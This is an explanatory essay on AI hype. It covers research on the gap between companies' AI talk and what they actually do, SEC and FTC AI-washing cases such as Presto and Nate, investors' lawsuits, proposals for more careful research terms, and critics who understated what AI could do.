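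CVs are an imperfect record of what a company does. A retailer that hires a contractor to build its AI system has carried out its plan without adding any experts, and Li would count that as talk without walk. But this can't easily explain why investors changed their minds about the talkers, whose shares should have kept their gains if the contractors had delivered.

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found much the same among listed non-financial companies in China from 2018 to 2025. They scored talk by multiplying how often a company's reports used AI keywords by an AI model's rating of how exaggerated its investor slides were. They scored action by combining the company's patents on core algorithms, its spending on AI assets and the pay of its key technical staff. Talk did not significantly predict later action, and the gap between the two was wider among companies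 that had trouble raising money. Companies that scored high on talk earned positive abnormal returns three to six months after disclosure and negative ones between six and twelve months.

*Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that ranks companies by the gap between their AI talk and their efforts, found that investors overvalued companies with large gaps for about three quarters. Pension funds and large mutual funds sold their shares in these companies after visiting them in person. Analysts' downgrades and selling by small investors followed. Small investors, who cannot inspect a factory, presumably bore more of the loss.

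The Chinese score's obvious weakness is that it relies on one AI system's judgment of what counts as exaggeration, and a company with a real breakthrough may also exaggerate in its slides. Still, three studies that measured companies' talk in different ways all found a correction within about a year, which is stronger evidence than any one of them. The dot-com gains lasted longer, since Cooper and his colleagues saw no reversal in the period they studied. The gains from a label probably last as long as the whole market is rising, and the AI studies measured companies against other shares in a rising market.

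Wen and Guo also found that industries with more AI talk later produced fewer high-quality patents, which gives some support to the sociologists' worry about wasted money. They interpret this as talk crowding out innovation, though companies in industries with few real uses for AI might also have had more reason to talk. But they cite a theory that a company short of cash can borrow against a high share price, so talking up AI may be rational, and in a few cases it may even pay for the AI.

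### How much is wording and how much is progress

Wording probably explains only a small part of what the public now expects of AI. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Weekly use gives people better evidence about a chatbot than advertisements do, which fits with the agreement between the public and Anthropic's staff about what AI can do now. Experience has not made people fonder of the industry. In the same poll, most respondents feared that AI would weaken human relationships and undermine people's sense of purpose, although users also described good results from it.

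Promotional claims can influence expectations more on questions that nobody can settle by trying a product, such as what unreleased models can do, when AGI will arrive, or what a startup with no customers has built. A reader's only evidence on these questions may be an announcement, which usually comes from the seller.

Investors' expectations are partly a response to real progress. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies by "AI beta", which measures how strongly a company's shares move with AI-related shares. Shares with a high AI beta returned more than the others, and the gap was wider around the days when leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek released major models. New models seem to give investors a reason to raise their estimates even of companies that did not develop those models. An important part of the extra return built up gradually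 between releases.

Together with the evidence on how companies talk about AI, this suggests a rough rule. When a company has little AI beyond mentions in its name or earnings calls, nearly all of the rise in its share price comes from the wording, and the rise usually doesn't last. When AI changes what a business can sell, progress probably accounts for most of the rise, though nobody has measured the proportion.

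Model releases are a poor way to measure how promotional claims affect expectations, because each one comes with a launch event, a list of favourable scores and a week of news coverage. Researchers could do better by comparing models that companies promoted equally hard but that independent testers rated very differently. If share prices rose as much for the weak models as for the strong ones, investors would be responding to the promotion rather than to the quality of the models.

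## How researchers, regulators and courts correct overstated claims

When talk about AI lifts a share price, the price tends to fall back within a year, but by then some investors have lost money and the company may still be making the claim. Regulators and private lawyers can punish false statements, and researchers can reply in public, test the product or propose more careful terms. Legal action works best when a company has hidden a fact, while public replies work best when outsiders can check the claim. Critics have also understated what AI can do, declaring limits that systems soon passed.

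### Puffery and material facts

American courts distinguish a boast from a false statement by asking whether a reasonable person would rely on it. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities such as shares. It also forbids true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor is substantially likely to consider it important. Puffery is praise too vague to meet that test, and judges dismiss lawsuits that rest on it, even if the praise was undeserved.

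Suppose a company sells software that answers restaurants' phones. "Our AI is revolutionary" is puffery, because no fact would prove it false. "Our AI will take most orders by 2028" is a forecast. Since 1995, US law has shielded listed companies from private lawsuits over most forecasts if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. "Our AI takes 95% of orders without human help" is a statement of present fact, which anyone with the call records can check.

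Defence lawyers expect many AI claims to count as puffery, or mere boasting. The law firm Akerman calls the puffery defence "particularly well-suited to AI capability statements" because these tend to express aspirations. It warns that the defence fails if the speaker adds specific figures, or if data from around the same time contradicted the statement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, applies a standard closer to the definition of hype. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can therefore win a case by proving that the seller lacked adequate evidence, without showing that the product fails.

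### Hidden workers and missing AI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, announced its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia said it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it described, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. In Delphia's case, the SEC did not have to judge how good a program must be to count as AI, because the firm lacked what it was advertising.

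Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that its product, Presto Voice, eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version built on Presto's own technology only turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India then read the text and entered every order. A better version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders. Before September 2022, Presto had also described a supplier's technology as its own.

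Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, by which it meant that the restaurant's own staff had not intervened. This is strategic polysemy in a company filing, because Presto had a narrow definition that fit its numbers while investors heard a much larger claim. The SEC judged the term by the impression it created and found it misleading. Presto's executives had seen the problem, and one objected in January 2023 that the company was quoting its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

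The SEC relied on a provision that requires proof only of negligence, not of intent to deceive. Presto corrected its statements in late 2023, after learning of the investigation. The January 2025 settlement was non-monetary (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). Nasdaq had already stopped trading in Presto's shares.

Criminal fraud is harder to prove because prosecutors must show intent. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger told investors AI did this without human intervention, while hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors also allege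 that the true automation rate was "effectively zero", that he restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and that he raised more than $40 million.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes his case as the first over AI disclosures to head towards a trial instead of a settlement, with a conference between the judge and the lawyers set for November 2026. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, the SEC had gone to court on an AI-washing theory once before, in June 2024, against the founder of the hiring startup Joonko. A verdict on Saniger would be useful because settlements leave the limits of the law untested.

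The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees cases about overstated AI claims as ordinary fraud cases with a new subject. It compares them with the SEC's case against Nikola, an electric lorry maker that released a promotional video in which a prototype seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Nikola paid $125 million, and its founder received a presidential pardon in March 2025. The SEC also accused the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, of inventing results for an AI product that was supposed to detect fake advertisement views. He later went to prison for a year and a day.

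In September 2024 the FTC began Operation AI Comply with five cases. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Another was against Ascend, which sold supposedly AI-powered online shops as a source of easy income. The FTC alleged that Ascend cost its customers at least $25 million. In 2025 the FTC pursued Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text.

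In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, one of its original five cases, on the grounds that the order burdened innovation in AI. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC had accused the company of giving people the means to deceive others, not of exaggerating what its software could do, so the reversal is weak evidence that the FTC will tolerate AI washing.

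### Investors' lawsuits

Shareholders can also sue as a group when a company's share price falls after bad news. Two consultancies track such suits involving AI. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) counts more than Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), presumably because CRA's includes cases in which AI is a smaller part of the complaint.

| Year | CRA | Cornerstone Research |
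|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 | 8 |
| 2022 | 13 | 6 |
| 2023 | 9 | 7 |
| 2024 | 23 | 15 |
| 2025 | 21 | 16 |
| 2026 | 7 (first quarter) | 15 (first half) |

Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026. They made up 13% of ordinary securities class actions but 73% of the market value that the defendants lost. Two of the suits accounted for $1,235 billion of the fall from the companies' highest values. These sums include falls across the whole market, so they don't measure what the alleged lies cost.

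More lawsuits over AI claims do not necessarily mean that companies are lying more, because more companies now make statements about AI that could lead to a suit. Milev and Flores report in *AI and Securities Class Action Litigation* that about 76% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their annual filings in 2025, up from 28% in 2021.

Most of the complaints concern business results rather than what the AI could do. Of CRA's 87 suits, 67 allege that the company misled investors about AI-related performance, demand or sales, and 37 allege AI washing. Many allege both. Lawyers may find missed sales easier to show than exaggerated abilities, so these counts don't necessarily mean that revenue forecasts do more damage.

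Lawyers disagree about how well AI-related securities suits do. Alston & Bird (2025) examined nine rulings on requests to dismiss and found that judges granted every request in whole or in part, so AI suits were no more likely than others to survive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* reports that AI suits are dismissed less often and settled more often than other securities suits. Both can be right, because a suit can continue after losing some of its claims, and nine rulings is a small sample.

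The rulings show how hard it is to sue successfully over exaggerated claims. Investors accused GitLab, a software company, of exaggerating with statements such as "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers". The court dismissed the suit in August 2025. According to the consultancy Keystone, the judge classed the statements as forecasts or puffery and found no adequate evidence that they were false or that the company intended to deceive. A judge also dismissed a suit over Tesla's promises about self-driving cars for similar reasons, according to the Daily Journal.

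In a suit closer to Presto's, investors alleged that Innodata sold cheap labour to AI firms and had no real AI itself. Innodata replied that calling its platform "state-of-the-art" was puffery, and that investors knew about its large overseas workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*. In April 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit against a "data engineering company", very probably Innodata, because the investor had not adequately alleged a false statement, an intent to deceive or a resulting loss (Mealey's, 2026).

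Private investors who negotiate a deal directly may have more success in court. Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's business court, ruled partly in favour of such a claim in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the ruling means that a company can be liable if it attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

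### Enforcement in 2026

The SEC is bringing fewer cases overall. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 enforcement actions and about $1.1 billion in payments in the year to September 2026, a continued decline. The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by these totals. In 2025 the agency set up a unit whose work includes fraud involving AI.

In October 2026 the SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, told Reuters that his staff were examining what AI companies tell investors (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). PYMNTS's *SEC's AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) connects this with worries about the cost of data centres and about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. If the SEC pursues those worries,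 its next cases may be more about whether customers will pay for the AI than whether it exists.

The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that GenesisAI, a startup that planned a marketplace for AI products, raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people while projecting revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and advertising a customer waiting list that did not exist. Its founder agreed to pay about $109,000 in all, about 2% of the money raised. A penalty of that size may deter a founder who would also lose their reputation, but it will not deter a large company.

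Elsewhere, regulators mostly use general rules against misleading advertising. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Late in 2025, South Korea's competition and consumer agencies reported about twenty suspected cases of AI washing in online shops, mostly household appliances advertised as AI that did little more than respond to a sensor. The agencies had the sellers change or remove the descriptions, a modest remedy that reaches shoppers before they buy.

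### Why "world model" is hard to prosecute

A company that sells a video generator as a "world model" has probably not broken any law. To win a case, a regulator or investor would need to show that the statement was false. "World model" has several accepted meanings in research, including a formal definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg that depends on what a simple probe can read from a network, and the product needs to fit only one of them.

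In principle, a company cannot defend a claim by defining its terms privately, because courts consider what a reasonable investor would understand. Presto's narrow definition of "non-intervention" did not protect it. But Presto had told investors specifically that a machine was taking the orders, and the records proved that people were. The term "world model" is vaguer. An investor might take it to mean that the system predicts the results of actions, that it has learned some physics, or only that it belongs to a fashionable kind of AI, and no company record could contradict all three readings.

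The other requirements of a securities fraud claim are also hard to meet. A judge could treat "world model" as puffery. If the company added that its model would one day train robots, that would be a forecast, which is harder to challenge. An employee who sincerely uses the term in a broad sense has no intent to deceive. Investors would also struggle to show that the share price fell because the market learned that the model does not take actions as input.

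A case becomes possible when the company makes a specific factual claim. "Robots trained in our world model succeed 95% of the time in customers' warehouses" is as easy to check as Presto's figures, and so is a statement that a demonstration ran without human operators. The law therefore gives companies some reason to prefer vague hype to precise claims in public.

### Changing the words

Researchers have tried to discourage vague terms because lawyers can do so little about them. The best-known proposal is *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind. He points out that asking a model who first walked on the Moon really means asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing. The model answers "Neil Armstrong", but Shanahan would not say that the bare model *knows* this, because it has no way to check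 its words against the world. He recommends that researchers regularly remind themselves how the systems work before using words such as "believes".

Shanahan distinguished the bare model from a larger system that contains it. In his view, words such as "belief" become more reasonable as a system gains ways to observe the world and act on it. Many systems in 2026 search the web, run programs and correct themselves after seeing the results, so his argument gives less reason for caution about such words now than it did in 2022.

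In a 2024 paper, *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni found that "emergent properties" had at least four meanings in the literature. Some researchers meant an ability for which nobody had explicitly trained a model, and others meant one that appears only in larger models. An ability could easily be emergent in one of these senses but not the other. Rogers and Luccioni recommend that researchers state which definition they use and what evidence supports it.

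This proposal is more practical because it doesn't require agreement on a neutral vocabulary. Reviewers could ask the same of any paper with "world model" in its title. It would do little for the public, who don't read the definitions. The experiments on humanlike wording suggest that replacing a few verbs in news articles would barely change readers' opinions either.

### Searching for promotional words

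Software might flag hype in research papers before publication. Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not*, tried to make this possible for biomedical research. They took 550 sentences from grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, each containing one of eleven words that claim novelty, such as "innovative" or "first". Three researchers then decided whether the word was promotional in each sentence.

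Researchers followed written steps to decide whether a word was hype. A word that expresses no positive judgement, such as "first" in "first step", is not hype. A word is hype if it is hyperbolic, or if it could be deleted without losing any meaning, as in "we developed innovative technologies". It is not hype if the sentence gives a reason for it. A word also counts as hype if the author intensifies it ("truly novel") or combines it with other words of praise.

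The three researchers disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Before the researchers discussed the cases, kappa was between 0.60 and 0.78 for each pair, which is reasonable agreement on a matter of taste. Afterwards it was at least 0.94, though this mostly reflects the discussion. They discarded thirteen sentences that they could not settle and classed 392 of the remaining 537 as hype. Batalo and colleagues then trained programs on these judgements and call the results promising.

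The guidelines treat "revolutionary" as hype almost automatically, and all fifty examples received that label. But Batalo and colleagues acknowledge that penicillin was revolutionary. Whether the word is hype depends on whether the evidence justifies it, which a program that sees only one sentence cannot determine.

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted 139 promotional words in the abstracts of 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. The words became more common in all 23 fields, and the increase sped up after 2023. Words that language models use unusually often also became more common, especially in computer science and engineering. AI may therefore be adding to the promotional tone of research, including research on AI.

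Both findings need some caution. The list includes "first" and "novel", but only about a third of the uses of those words in the grant applications were promotional, so a simple count exaggerates the amount of hype. "Groundbreaking" is both a promotional word and one that language models use often, so the two measures would rise together to some extent whatever the cause. Neither problem easily accounts for the long rise before 2023, unless authors came to use the same words more neutrally.

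A detector that looks for promotional adjectives would have missed most of the claims that misled people about AI. The headline "Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension" and the title "Video generation models as world simulators" contain none. Software would have to compare the wording with the experiment to catch such claims.

### Promises to cure disease

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on American television in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Hassabis had credibility because he had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

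Scientists who develop drugs have mostly answered that finding a molecule is not the slow part. The chemist Derek Lowe, who writes about the industry for *Science*, has argued for years that about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because researchers chose the wrong biological target. Suppose a drug takes five years to find and seven to test. An AI system that found it in one year would cut the total from twelve years to eight, but nine in ten drugs would still fail. Doubling the success rate would double the number of new medicines, but AI would have to predict how a drug will act in a sick person, and there is far less data on that than on protein shapes.

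Amodei had anticipated this objection. He wrote that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only a little, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit, and that a very effective drug would pass faster. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI will find such drugs. Researchers can test this long before all diseases are cured, by checking whether drugs designed with AI succeed more often than other drugs in trials that measure benefit to patients.

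Some of the doubters are sympathetic to the companies. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine and considers himself a Hassabis "superfan". The doubters object mainly to the predicted dates. Someone with cancer who hears that a cure is ten years away may base decisions on that forecast, so it needs better evidence than one about video games.

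### Literacy or political opposition

Many critics want to teach people to judge such claims for themselves. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advise readers to distinguish between the different technologies called AI. They think programs that generate text and images are useful but often oversold, and that programs that predict people's futures, such as whether a job applicant will do well, often cannot work as advertised.

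In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna suggest asking what exactly a system automates, what goes into it and comes out, and who benefits. They treat AI literacy as partly political, and also recommend ridicule, refusing to use the products, and supporting workers who resist them.

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green, Chowdhary and Zhang (2026) reject literacy as the main remedy. They argue that hype is harmful mainly because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, spreads AI rapidly and leaves the public little say, rather than because it is inaccurate. They recommend "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of those who hype AI and building enough collective power to choose a different course.

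Their argument has the clear advantage of recognizing that knowledge alone is not enough. A teacher who learns that a school's new AI tutor is overrated still cannot stop the school from buying it, but a union or an elected school board might. The argument also holds if AI systems work as claimed, because a system that really can prove theorems may concentrate power even more than one that can't.

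But calling all of this hype makes the word mean something like "promotion of a harmful project". Accurate claims would then count as hype, and people who disagree about the politics would have no common way to decide whether a statement is hype. In practice, critics also need to be accurate. Campaigners who tell a school board that a tutor doesn't work will lose the argument if the board tries it and finds that it does. They would have a stronger case with objections that hold even if the tutor works, such as the cost or the loss of teachers' jobs.

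Nobody seems to have compared literacy and contestation directly as remedies. Literacy suits someone deciding whether to buy a product or believe a headline, while contestation suits decisions that individuals can't make alone.

### The critics' own record

Sam Bowman, a linguist who had built a nine-task test of language understanding, warned of the opposite error in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021): stating less about a system's abilities than the evidence shows. His main example was an experiment by Jia and Liang in which a distracting sentence sharply lowered the scores of reading systems. Jia and Liang reported their result accurately, but later researchers kept citing it as proof that current systems were fragile, without saying that the systems tested were from 2017. Newer systems did far better on the same test.

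Bowman argued that researchers who are visibly wrong about what AI can do lose credibility, which makes it harder for them to persuade anyone about real harms, such as biased software that screens job applicants. He also argued that underclaiming leaves governments and researchers less prepared for much more powerful systems. He advised authors to name the system they tested, compare it with the best available and avoid general statements about what "models" cannot do. Bowman wrote the paper as an academic and later joined Anthropic. Events have mostly supported his argument.

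Several claimed limits on AI did not last long. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if the model were vastly larger than GPT-3. OpenAI's models answered that question correctly within about a year. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Marcus can fairly reply that recent systems often combine neural networks with other software, such as proof checkers, as he had long recommended, but a reader of the title would have expected progress to slow.

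In 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter cited GPT-3's answer to a nonsensical question as evidence that there was nothing behind its words. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date. In 2023, after seeing newer systems, he said publicly that his beliefs about AI had been badly shaken. Bender and Koller's prediction about the octopus and the bear failed in a similar way, though their definition of understanding may still hold.

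Understating a technology's abilities can also serve a commercial purpose. When the founder of a world-model company says that language models are a dead end, he is lowering investors' expectations of his rivals. Nobody sues over that, and journalists who would distrust his boasts often accept his dismissal of rivals as independent criticism.

Critics were right that Google had staged its Gemini video and that GPT-4's bar exam percentile depended on a weak comparison group. In both cases they had checked a particular claim about a particular system. Their failed predictions were mostly about what a whole class of systems could never do.

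### How quickly corrections came

Corrections have come days to years after the claims. The table gives the time from the claim, or from the first claim if there were several, to the event that exposed the overstatement.

| Claim | Time to correction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Richtech Robotics' partnership with Microsoft (2026) | 2 days | Microsoft denied it, and investors sued within a week |
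| Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems (2025) | Days | An OpenAI executive deleted his post |
| Presto's ordering without humans (2022) | About 1 year | Detailed disclosures, but no fine |
| Nate's automatic shopping (about 2018) | About 4 years | The company collapsed in 2023, and prosecutors charged its founder in 2025 |
| GenesisAI's projections (2019) | More than 6 years | About $109,000 and an injunction |

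The Richtech dates come from the investors' complaint, as CRA summarises it. The correction was fast because Microsoft knew whether it had a partnership and had a reason to speak up. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, could also see at once what was wrong with the post about them. In the other three cases, only people inside the company knew the decisive facts. Several Presto executives knew that people were entering the orders, but investors learned this only after the SEC began to investigate. Protecting employees who report such facts might therefore speed up corrections more than another definition of AI washing would.

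Independent tests can lead a company to change its product as well as its claims. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the health-records company Epic meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on the records of about 27,000 patients and found that the program missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis. Its overall accuracy was well below the figures Epic had given hospitals. Epic disputed the study, but in 2022 it redesigned the program and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients.

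Wong and colleagues could run that test only because their hospital already had the program and the patients' records. Most buyers have neither the data nor the time, and companies often also control access to new AI models. Even a sound correction may change little if no decision depends on it, as happened with the correction to GPT-4's bar exam percentile.
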